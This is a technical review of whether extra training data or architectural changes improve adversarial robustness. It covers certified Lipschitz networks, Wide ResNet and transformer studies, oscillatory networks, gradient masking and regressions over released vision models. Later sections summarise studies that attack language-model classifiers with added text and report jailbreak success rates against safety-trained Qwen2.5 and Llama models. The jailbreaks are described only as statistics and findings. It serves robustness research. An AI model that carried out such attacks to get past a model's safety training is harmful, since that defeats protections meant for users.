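LipNeXt also provides evidence that the effects of data and network size depend on each other. Without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. In still larger networks, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 79.2% to 81.7% at 36/255 and from 54.9% to 55.8% at 108/255.

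On ImageNet, which has 25 times as many training images, larger networks helped without any generated data. In tests on 400 of the classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt in steps from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with a gain at every step. On the full dataset at radius 36/255, generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 37.6% to 40.7%, while a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 41.2% without them. At this scale, changing the network raised accuracy slightly more than adding data did, but the new network had a different design and more than 20 times as many parameters.

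### What certificates leave open

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so it can rise either because the network became more robust or because the certificate became tighter. A 1-Lipschitz network whose scores change more slowly than the constraint allows is more robust than its certificate indicates, and more data could change the size of this gap. Attacking the same networks would help separate the two explanations, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

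Certificates also depend on correct code. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of a published certification program uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. One common weakness is estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant with an iterative method that approaches it from below. If the method stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues also warn that LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic makes its guarantee depend on numerical accuracy throughout training.

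The 1-Lipschitz constraint limits which architectures researchers can compare. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. These experiments therefore can't show how much data a certified transformer would need. The constraint also lowers certified accuracy on large datasets. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, while Salman and colleagues' smoothed 50-layer ResNet, which doesn't have this constraint, reached 45% on a sample of 500 test images in 2019. Neither model used extra data.

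## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the data fixed

The reverse experiment leaves the training images alone and changes the network. Schmidt and colleagues ran a small one on MNIST, to see whether the thresholding step that removed the need for extra data in the Bernoulli model would also help on real images. They replaced the first convolutional layer with a fixed layer that computes two numbers from each pixel value x:

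$$a=\max(0,\;x-\varepsilon),\qquad b=\max(0,\;x-(1-\varepsilon))$$

With ε = 0.1, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.1, but a and b both stay at zero. Lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.9 changes both a and b, but a − b stays at 0.8. Later layers can therefore undo the attack by subtracting b from a. This doesn't work on a mid-grey pixel, where moving x from 0.4 to 0.6 changes a − b from 0.3 to 0.5.

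With this layer, networks needed far fewer digits to reach good robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the layer alone brought them close to the best results of the time. It added no capacity, since the original network could have learned the same filters. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take every shade, the layer made no significant difference. The benefit of extra training digits therefore depends on the network's first layer, whose own effect varies by dataset.

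### Redesigning the residual network

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks, a family that includes Wide ResNets. These networks are stacks of blocks that each add their output to their input. In networks the size of a WideResNet-70-16, the team changed the block design in four steps while keeping the parameter count between 262 and 270 million. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step attack rose from 54.5% to 57.8%. The largest gain, 1.4 points, came from splitting each convolution into a chain of smaller ones.

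They also varied the number of blocks and channels in each of the network's three stages. The best networks had a small last stage, and for a given amount of computation, deep and narrow networks beat shallow and wide ones until they became too narrow. A network built to these rules beat WideResNet-70-16 despite having a fourteenth of the parameters and using an eighth of the computation, so parameter count is a poor summary of architecture. Huang and colleagues go further and report no substantial correlation between robustness and either depth or width, but their rank correlations are 0.56 for depth and 0.22 for width, which support the claim better for width than for depth.

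Their best network, RobustResNet-A4, has 147 million parameters and reached 61.10% under AutoAttack without extra data. They compare it with two earlier results from a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters. Gowal and colleagues got 57.20% from that network using a version of the TRADES loss and weight averaging. Another team raised this to 60.07% by adding CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Huang and colleagues built on the CutMix recipe, so about 2.9 of the 3.9 points between the lowest and highest results came from training and 1.0 from the architecture. The 2.9 points are not purely an effect of the recipe, because CutMix alters the training images.

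The gain from the new design depends on the training. The next table compares networks that need about the same computation per image.

| Networks compared | Training | Wide ResNet | New design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 and RobustResNet-A4 | Basic: TRADES, 100 epochs | 52.8% | 56.3% | 3.5 |
| WideResNet-70-16 and RobustResNet-A4 | Stronger: weight averaging and CutMix | 60.1% | 61.1% | 1.0 |
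| WideResNet-28-10 and RobustResNet-A1 | Basic | 51.7% | 54.4% | 2.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 and RobustResNet-A1 | Stronger | 57.5% | 59.4% | 1.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 and RobustResNet-A1 | Strong recipes with 500,000 extra photographs | 62.8% | 63.7% | 0.9 |

For the smaller pair, extra photographs added 5.3 points to the Wide ResNet and 4.3 to the new design, which may mean that a better architecture partly replaces data. But outside the basic recipe, the Wide ResNet figures come from other laboratories, whose training was not identical, so a one-point difference is weak evidence. The new design's lead also varied with the loss function. Under the 40-step attack, the smaller new network led the smaller Wide ResNet by 5.1 points with ordinary adversarial training, 2.6 with TRADES and 1.5 with MART, a loss that gives more weight to misclassified images.

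### Single components on ImageNet

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained over 150 networks on ImageNet, most with about 26 million parameters, the size of a ResNet-50. They argue that earlier studies let network size vary, which made it hard to tell whether robustness gains came from better design or larger size. The table shows some of the changes they tested individually, with robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack at ε = 4/255.

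| Change to ResNet-50 | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | – |
| 7×7 filters in the blocks | 34.7% | +4.2 |
| SiLU, a smooth activation function | 34.1% | +3.6 |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks per stage instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 33.3% | +2.9 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation, which rescales each channel | 32.6% | +2.2 |
| Filters with wide gaps (dilation 3) | 28.0% | −2.5 |

These gains don't simply add up. Three changes to the network's width raised robust accuracy by 0.8, 1.6 and 1.7 points when made separately, but by only 0.6 points when combined. Peng and colleagues combined changes that worked well together in RobArch-S, which is about the same size as ResNet-50 and was 9.2 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

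Keeping the number of parameters fixed doesn't keep computation fixed. For example, a network that shrinks the image later applies the same weights to larger images, which takes more computation. The search also used a fast form of adversarial training with one-step attacks. This training sometimes fails. With 3×3 or 5×5 filters in the first layer, the network learned to resist only the one-step attack and had no robustness against PGD. The search might have tested those filters fairly with a stronger training method.

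Both component studies found that extra depth helps more than extra width and that the last stage should be small. Their results differ on squeeze-and-excitation. Huang and colleagues found that it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point until they added a connection that bypasses it. They also found that smooth activation functions mostly failed to beat the standard ReLU under their basic training recipe but helped under the stronger one. A gain of two or three points from one component may therefore not carry over to another dataset or recipe.

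### Changing only the first layers

Vision transformers and ConvNeXts usually begin with a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate squares. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a ConvStem, a few small overlapping convolutions that shrink the image gradually. This barely changed the number of parameters. They trained every network against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet-1k with the same recipe, starting from weights trained on clean images and training for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. They then tested each network with AutoAttack, using the ℓ∞ limit from training and an ℓ2 limit of 2, which was not used in training.

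| Network | ℓ∞, patch stem | ℓ∞, ConvStem | ℓ2, patch stem | ℓ2, ConvStem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 49.5% | 38.0% | 48.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2% | 45.9% | 36.6% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 50.4% |

The ConvStem adds 0.9 to 4.1 points under the attack used in training and 10 to 13 points under the one not used in training. Someone who tested ConvNeXt-T only under ℓ∞ would conclude that the stem hardly matters.

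The ConvStem networks had an extra 100 epochs of ordinary training because no ready-made clean versions existed. This extra training can't explain the whole gain, since the ConvStem also raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.5 to 2.6 points when adversarial training began from random weights. The training recipe had a much larger effect than the stem. Going from random weights, light augmentation and 50 epochs to the full recipe raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 11 to 14 points for every network.

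### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Early studies that suggested transformers were more robust often compared a large, newly trained transformer with a smaller or older convolutional network. Bai and colleagues tested the claim in *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021). According to Peng and colleagues, that paper found that a transformer and a ResNet with a smooth activation function were about equally robust when their sizes matched. Singh and colleagues add that the training schemes also had to be similar.

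Their own ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S allow a closer comparison because they are similar in size and computation and were trained on the same images. With patch stems, the convolutional network leads by 4.6 points under ℓ∞. With ConvStems, the lead shrinks to 1.4 points, and under ℓ2 the transformer is 2.0 points ahead. The two smaller gaps are uncertain because each figure comes from 5,000 test images.

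The isotropic ConvNeXt helps explain the larger gap because it has a transformer's layout, which keeps the image at one resolution after the stem, but uses convolution instead of attention. With patch stems, it scores within 0.2 points of ViT-S, so nearly all of ConvNeXt-T's 4.6-point lead comes from its layout, in which resolution falls in stages, rather than from convolution. With ConvStems, the isotropic layout scores 2.2 points higher with attention than with convolution. Comparing a transformer with a convolutional network therefore changes several design choices at once, and their effects partly cancel.

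### Do transformers gain more from extra data?

A transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so it might need more examples and gain more from them. Wu and colleagues trained the transformer ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and generated images. Its robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with CIFAR-10 alone, 62.6% when a tenth of the images were generated and 73.8% when nine tenths were, a total gain of 16.9 points. The robust accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 rose by 10.6 points, from 60.1% under the best recipe above to 70.7% with 50 million generated images.

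On these figures the transformer gains about six points more, but its baseline is probably too low. In the baseline run it went through the same 50,000 images 1,000 times, and Wu and colleagues kept each network's final checkpoint instead of its best one, so robust overfitting may have lowered its score. ViT-B/2 did best with 90% generated images, whereas earlier work had found 80% best for Wide ResNets, and Wu and colleagues take this as another sign that transformers need more data. But at 80% the transformer scored only 0.25 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

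In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a transformer overtook a ConvNeXt as both the networks and the dataset grew. These results also make it plausible that transformers gain more from extra data, but how much more is unknown.

### How large architecture gains usually are

With the data fixed and similar training, most of the architecture changes above add between half a point and five points. RobArch-S, which combines many changes, is an exception with a gain of 9.2 points. For comparison, 500,000 extra photographs added roughly 4 to 9 points to networks of fixed design on CIFAR-10.

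Gains from architecture also look smaller among the strongest models. With the same generated images and 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 beat the WideResNet-70-16 by 0.6 points. According to Wu and colleagues, a heavily modified Wide ResNet had improved on the previous record by 0.4 points.

### A network of oscillators

One line of work reports an architecture effect more than ten times as large. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced ordinary neurons with small rotating arrows. Each neuron xᵢ is a vector of length 1, and the network updates it several times in each layer:

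$$x_i\leftarrow\mathrm{normalise}\Big(x_i+\gamma\big[\Omega_i x_i+\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\big(c_i+\textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\big)\big]\Big)$$

The matrix Ωᵢ makes the arrow rotate by itself. The input cᵢ and the other arrows xⱼ pull it towards or away from their directions, with learned strengths Jᵢⱼ. The projection keeps only the part of the pull perpendicular to the arrow, γ sets the step size, and normalising restores the length to 1. If an attack disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours may pull them back into alignment.

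A convolutional version trained on unmodified CIFAR-10 images without any attacks scored 58.9% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, while an ordinary ResNet-18 and a vision transformer scored 0.0%.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, combined this encoder with predictive pretraining, in which a network learns without labels to predict its representation of one altered copy of an image from another copy. They pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself, so no new images entered. Their experiment crosses the two factors:

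| Network | Without pretraining | With predictive pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.31% | 0.17% |
| Oscillatory network | 64.98% | 76.63% |

The paper's text gives 0.31% for the pretrained ResNet-50 and its table gives 0.17%, but both are practically zero. Taken at face value, the new encoder adds about 65 points. Pretraining adds another 11.7 points, but only in the oscillatory network, and that gain includes the effect of over three times as much training computation. The final score is higher than the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained Wide ResNet, although the tests differed.

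### When gradients mislead the attack

Those scores are upper bounds on robustness, and may be loose. If the gradient of the loss points the wrong way, a problem called gradient masking, an attack that follows it fails and the network appears robust. Unusual networks are especially prone to this because attack designers developed their default settings on ordinary ones.

Randomness is one cause. The oscillatory network starts its arrows in random directions, so the same image gives a different gradient on each run. PGD uses only the sign of the loss gradient at each pixel. If that gradient averages 0.1 across runs, with a standard deviation of 1, a single run gives the right sign 54% of the time. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many runs. In this example, averaging 20 runs gives the right sign 67% of the time, and averaging 1,000 runs gives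 it 99.9% of the time. Habibi and colleagues used 20 runs in their main test, but whether that is enough depends on how noisy their gradients are.

The pretrained oscillatory network passes two of several checks that can expose misleading gradients. A stronger attack should find more adversarial examples, and accuracy fell from 79.8% with 10 PGD steps to 76.1% with 100. An attack that uses gradients should also reduce accuracy more than one that doesn't, and accuracy was higher than under PGD, at 81.8%, under Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs.

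It fails a third check, which is that an attack using the target's own weights should be stronger than adversarial examples made for a different network. Images crafted to fool a ResNet-50 reduced the pretrained oscillatory network's accuracy to 70.6%, six points below its AutoAttack score. AutoAttack therefore missed many adversarial examples, and the network's true robust accuracy is at most 70.6%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the result further. If each oscillatory network is assigned its lowest score under any reported attack, the gain from pretraining falls from 11.7 points to 5.6.

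Some of the ablation results are also odd. When Miyato and colleagues removed the projection from the update, robust accuracy fell from 64.9% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9%. Yet because of the normalisation, the projection affects only how far each arrow turns in a step, not the direction it turns. Using arrows with four dimensions instead of two cut the pretrained network's robust accuracy from 76.6% to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the dynamics resist attack only in a narrow range of settings, but it could equally be that the gradients are uninformative in that range. Their results also include two runs with identical listed settings that scored 75.9% and 30.1%.

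A version without random starting directions scored 76.8%, so noise alone can't account for the result, though repeated updates can distort gradients even without randomness. This version would be easier to test, because the full four-attack AutoAttack is designed for networks that always give the same output for the same input. The 65-point effect shouldn't be compared with the one-to-five-point gains of adversarially trained networks until an attack designed for these dynamics has also failed.

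## Comparisons of released vision and language models

Large-scale adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so controlled experiments cover a limited range of datasets and networks. Testing models that other teams have already trained and released takes less, and the largest training set in such a comparison can be thousands of times the size of the smallest. But released models differ in many ways at once, so researchers have to separate the effect of data from that of architecture statistically.

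### Thirty-six vision models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They included ordinary supervised networks, CLIP models and self-supervised models such as DINOv2, a family of transformers. The tests changed ImageNet pictures in six groups of ways:

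- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- a translucent pattern of circles laid over the picture;
- translucent patterns of polygons in several layouts;
- the main object cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background;
- common corruptions such as blur, noise and bad weather;
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after the change, so a lower rate is better. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged it within each group and then across the six groups. The average ranged from 10.3% for the largest DINOv2 model to nearly 50% for a ResNet-50. They then fitted lines relating this average to the logarithms of the number of training images and the number of parameters.

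| Variables in the regression | Change per tenfold increase in data | Change per tenfold increase in model size |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | −3.16 points | – |
| Model size only | – | −13.39 points |
| Both | −0.46 points | −12.53 points |

In the data-only regression, the predicted success rate falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion. With model size held constant, the same increase in data lowers the predicted rate by only 2 percentage points.

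### Why the data effect shrinks

Larger datasets usually go with larger models. If a regression leaves out model size, its data coefficient therefore includes part of the effect of size, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Let k be the average increase in the logarithm of model size when the logarithm of dataset size rises by 1. For least-squares regressions, the coefficients then satisfy

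$$-3.16=-0.46-12.53\,k$$

which gives k = 0.215. Calculating k directly from the model and dataset sizes in the paper gives almost the same value, 0.216. A model with ten times as much data therefore has, on average, 10^0.215 or about 1.6 times as many parameters. That difference in size accounts for 12.53 × 0.215 = 2.70 of the 3.16 points. If the joint regression is right, about 85% of the apparent effect of data comes from the larger models.

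The size coefficient barely changes because it absorbs only a small effect of data. A model with ten times as many parameters has about 85 times as much data on average, but at 0.46 points per tenfold increase in data, that difference accounts for only 0.9 points.

Zimmerli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between dataset size and model size. The correlation measures how closely the two rise together, while k measures how much one rises with the other. These measures can differ widely because the largest dataset here is about 18,500 times the size of the smallest, while the largest model is only 146 times the size of the smallest. The 0.59 also appears to have been calculated from the raw sizes. The regression uses their logarithms, which have a correlation of about 0.65 based on the listed sizes.

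A correlation of 1 would make it impossible to separate the effects of dataset size and model size, because one would fully determine the other. At 0.65, more than half of the variation in dataset size is unrelated to model size, and the overlap makes the data coefficient only about 30% less precise. Zimmerli and colleagues transformed the two variables into uncorrelated combinations before fitting, but this doesn't separate the effects any further, because fitting both combinations and converting back gives the same coefficients as an ordinary regression.

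A bigger problem is that some models lie far from the fitted formula. For the BEiTv2 model with 86 million parameters and 14 million training images, the formula predicts an attack success rate of 35.0%, but the measured rate is 20.1%. For the largest DINOv2 model, it predicts 20.4%, but the measured rate is 10.3%. The paper gives no standard errors for the coefficients. If a typical miss is about 8 points, the standard error of the data coefficient is about 1.2 points, and the true effect of ten times as much data could be anything from a 3-point fall in attack success rate to a 2-point rise. The data-only figure is therefore too unreliable to show that data has almost no effect.

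### Data quality and model families

Neither regression includes data quality, and this omission can hide part of the effect of data size. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted separate lines for web-crawled and other datasets, the attack success rate fell by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in data in both groups, but the line for web-crawled data was about 6.6 points higher. Because the largest datasets come from the web, combining the groups flattens the slope to 3.16. The slope of 4.4 is probably too steep, though, because the separate lines don't adjust for model size, and leaving out model size exaggerates the effect of data.

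Comparing models with the same architecture avoids most of the problem with model size. Zimmerli and colleagues found that CLIP models of a given architecture were almost always more robust when trained on larger datasets. One pair used the same vision transformer, trained on either a 400-million-image or a 2.5-billion-image version of the MetaCLIP web collection. The attack success rate was 27.1% with the smaller version and 24.3% with the larger, a drop of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. Based on the paper's model list, the two networks appear to have had different activation functions, so even this pair isn't perfectly matched.

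In a pair of BEiTv2 models, adding ImageNet-21k to the fine-tuning data lowered the success rate from 25.4% to 20.1%. However, the model with more data also had an extra stage of training. Two of the 24 tests account for about half the drop. On objects pasted onto one kind of noisy background, the success rate fell from 61.1% to 23.9%, while most other tests changed by a few points. These are only two pairs, but both suggest that data has a much larger effect than the 0.46 points in the joint regression.

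DINOv2 did very well with only 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models, which learn from images and captions as CLIP does, nearly matched the largest DINOv2 model after training on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's success with less data to better curation. But DINOv2 also uses a different training method, so its success can't be credited to curation alone.

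The way a dataset is filtered can also make a model more robust to some image changes and less robust to others. A CLIP model trained on 2 billion filtered images had almost the same average attack success rate as the larger MetaCLIP model (24.0% and 24.3%). Changes of hue fooled the CLIP model less often (10.8% compared with 14.5%), but the most opaque circles fooled it more often (87.7% compared with 77.3%). Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

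The regression treats the 36 models as independent, although many are closely related. Twelve are CLIP models, and all four DINOv2 models were trained on the same images. The sample contains only 11 distinct dataset sizes. Models in the same family also tended to have the same weaknesses, so adding another model from that family provides less information than adding an unrelated one. Model size is also measured inconsistently. The same type of vision transformer is counted as 88 million parameters in an ordinary classifier but 150 million in CLIP, where the total includes the text encoder.

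### Fixed changes are not worst-case attacks

None of these tests used gradients to search for the change most likely to fool a particular model. They measure resistance to fixed or random changes, some of them quite large, rather than robust accuracy under a threat model. A model that these changes rarely fool could still fail completely under AutoAttack, which reduces ordinary networks to about 0% robust accuracy. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based attacks might give different trends.

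The apparent benefit of more data also depends on the choice of tests. The success rate fell most steeply with dataset size on the artistic pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large web collections contain many paintings and sketches, so models trained on them have learned from similar images. This benefit may not extend to attacks that make small changes to photographs.

Training on the altered images can matter more than either data quantity or model size. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a ResNet-50 for three epochs on ImageNet pictures, half of which had polygon patterns over them. On a pattern of 20-sided polygons that none of the versions had seen in training, the attack's success rate fell from 46.8% to below 16%, with the same architecture and photographs. The protection didn't carry over well to patterns with new colours.

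### Which language models share their training text

Language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from a large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune them for particular tasks or train them to refuse harmful requests. Released model families usually include several sizes, and comparing them can isolate the effect of size only if all the models learned from the same text.

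Pythia meets this condition best. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every size on the same text in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. They also released 154 checkpoints per model, which are copies saved during training. Other families are less suitable:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion tokens for every size |
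| Gemma 3 | 1 billion to 27 billion | from 2 trillion tokens for the smallest to 14 trillion for the largest |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion to 72 billion | 12 trillion tokens for the smallest, about 7 trillion for the larger standard models |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion to 72 billion | drawn from an unreleased collection of 18 trillion tokens |

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on seven times as much text. A comparison across Gemma 3 sizes would therefore have the same problem as the vision regression. In Qwen2, the bias could run in the opposite direction, because the smallest model was trained on the most text, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes the increase to 18 trillion tokens, but outsiders can't inspect the data or check exactly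 what each model size was trained on.

### Model size with and without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, revised 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. They fine-tuned each model as a classifier on 20,000 examples of a task, such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review was positive. The attacker could add a short text to each input, and the success rate again included only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

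Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to below 20% against the largest, but on spam it rose between models of 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. The Pythia models all learned from the same text, so differences in pretraining data can't explain this inconsistency.

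Model size made less difference to robustness in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Qwen2.5 was trained on much more data. If so, the effect of size depends on the amount of data. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of data, because the families also differ in architecture, the kind of training text and later training, and the Qwen2.5 models in the study covered a narrower range of sizes.

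Adversarial training had a more regular effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness, as in the spam experiments of *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*.

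This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models learn more from each attacked example. Those that started with an advantage kept it but didn't increase it, so part of their apparent efficiency comes from a better starting point. Larger models did generalise better when Howe and colleagues moved the added text slightly within the input, keeping more of their robustness. When they moved it much further, models of every size lost most of their protection.

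Models with safety training usually become harder to attack as they get larger. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that attempts to make Qwen2.5 models answer harmful requests succeeded 70.8% of the time against the smallest model and 12.6% against the largest. In the Llama family, the rate fell from 65.6% at 1 billion parameters to 17.4% at 70 billion. Howe and colleagues also found that safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5 became steadily more robust with size. They think larger models learn more efficiently from safety training, as they do from adversarial training. These comparisons can't confirm that explanation, because developers may also have trained the sizes differently.

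Results are again mixed for models without adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers three models that score the quality of answers, apparently all trained without it. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

Comparing a few unrelated models can't establish whether more training data improves adversarial robustness. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models from five developers and reports that size doesn't predict robustness. With seven models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The lack of a significant correlation is therefore weak evidence that size has no effect, especially since the models also differ in data, architecture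 and safety training.

### Does more pretraining text help at a fixed size?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have pretrained language models of the same size on different amounts of text and then compared their robustness to adversarial inputs. The closest studies each vary something else or measure a different kind of robustness.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, used Pythia's checkpoints to track robustness during pretraining. They made tiny changes to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, leaving the text itself unchanged, and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. In models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, this accuracy rose as pretraining continued. The rise coincided with the growth of a few internal values that were far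 larger than the rest.

Later Pythia checkpoints were trained on more text, but they also had more weight updates. In smaller networks, Fahradyan and colleagues found that robustness could start to rise on a fixed training set long after clean accuracy had levelled off. Longer training can therefore improve this kind of robustness without new data, so the trend in Pythia can't be credited to the additional text. The improvement was also limited. In one test of the 160-million-parameter model, only 6.6% of predictions stayed the same under attack.

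Differences between checkpoints may also be partly random. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, the first version of their study, Howe, Zajac and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models from several checkpoints in the last tenth of pretraining, which differed by at most about 30 billion of the 300 billion tokens. The choice of checkpoint still changed robustness at least as much as a tenfold difference in model size. If one early checkpoint is compared with one late one, an apparent effect of data could therefore be mostly noise.

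Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varying the content of the pretraining text but not its amount. They used models with 1 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens from one of 25 data recipes (different text sources and filtering methods), with three pretraining runs per recipe. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests.

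The data recipe explained 49% of the variation in this failure rate, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. Data content seems to matter at a fixed model size and amount of text, but variation between repeated runs of the same pretraining can matter almost as much.

This randomness makes single-model comparisons unreliable. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the full set's ranking 23.4% of the time. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the averages varied between recipes (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduced the typical error to 2.0 points. An experiment on the amount of text would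 probably need similar repetition, unless the effect was much larger than the differences between these recipes.

Two other studies vary the amount of pretraining text, but they test changes to a model's weights rather than its inputs. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that models become more sensitive to such changes as they are pretrained on more tokens, which can make later fine-tuning less effective. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tests random weight changes across 36 combinations of model size (30 to 600 million parameters) and amount of text. Neither study shows how its models would respond to adversarial text, but the second shows that a crossed design is practical for small language models.

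## How to measure the two effects separately

Separating the effect of data from that of architecture requires at least four networks, with two architectures each trained on a smaller and a larger dataset. Released models rarely form such a set, but a few published experiments include one.

### Three effects from four networks

Let R(a, d) be the robust accuracy of architecture a trained on dataset d. The value 0 stands for the old architecture or the smaller dataset, and 1 for the new architecture or the larger dataset. The data effect D for a fixed architecture and the architecture effect A for a fixed dataset are

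$$D_a=R(a,1)-R(a,0),\qquad A_d=R(1,d)-R(0,d)$$

The interaction I is the extra amount that the new architecture gains from the data:

$$I=D_1-D_0=A_1-A_0=R(1,1)-R(1,0)-R(0,1)+R(0,0)$$

Gowal and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of 12 sizes on CIFAR-10, with and without 500,000 extra photographs. The table lists their smallest and largest networks.

| Network | CIFAR-10 only | With extra photographs | Data effect |
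|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 |
| WideResNet-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% | 7.90 |
| Architecture effect | 2.44 | 2.73 | Interaction: 0.29 |

The data effect is about three times the architecture effect, where "architecture" means only depth and width. The interaction is too small to distinguish from zero. Each figure for the smaller network is an average of ten runs, which varied by about 0.25 points, but each figure for the larger network comes from the better of two runs. If the larger network's results vary as much, the interaction has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points.

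Across all 12 network sizes, the data effect ranged from 7.3 to 8.5 points. It averaged 7.5 for the four narrowest networks and 8.0 for the eight wider ones. That difference is more than twice its standard error, so wider networks probably gained slightly more from the photographs. Depth made no clear difference.

### Why the split depends on the order

The total gain from changing both data and architecture is D₀ + A₀ + I. Dividing it by changing one factor at a time assigns the whole interaction, I, to the factor changed second. The order hardly matters in the table above, but it matters more in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which used generated images.

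| Network | 1 million images | 50 million images | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35% | 67.17% | 3.82 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 65.54% | 70.69% | 5.15 |
| Architecture effect | 2.19 | 3.52 | Interaction: 1.33 |

The total gain is 7.34 points, and it can be correctly divided between data and architecture in two ways, depending on which is changed first. If the images are added first and the network is then enlarged, data accounts for 3.82 points and architecture for 3.52, so the two look about equally important. In the reverse order, architecture accounts for 2.19 points and data for 5.15, so data looks more than twice as important.

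The same problem arises wherever people explain a difference by changing one thing at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes it for banks' forecasts of loan losses. *Concorde* (2025) gives a more extreme example from processor design. Shrinking a processor's cache first and then its load queue, which holds pending memory reads, made the queue look about nine times as important as the cache. In the reverse order, the queue seemed to have almost no effect. Either part could largely compensate for the other, so the processor slowed sharply only when both were small.

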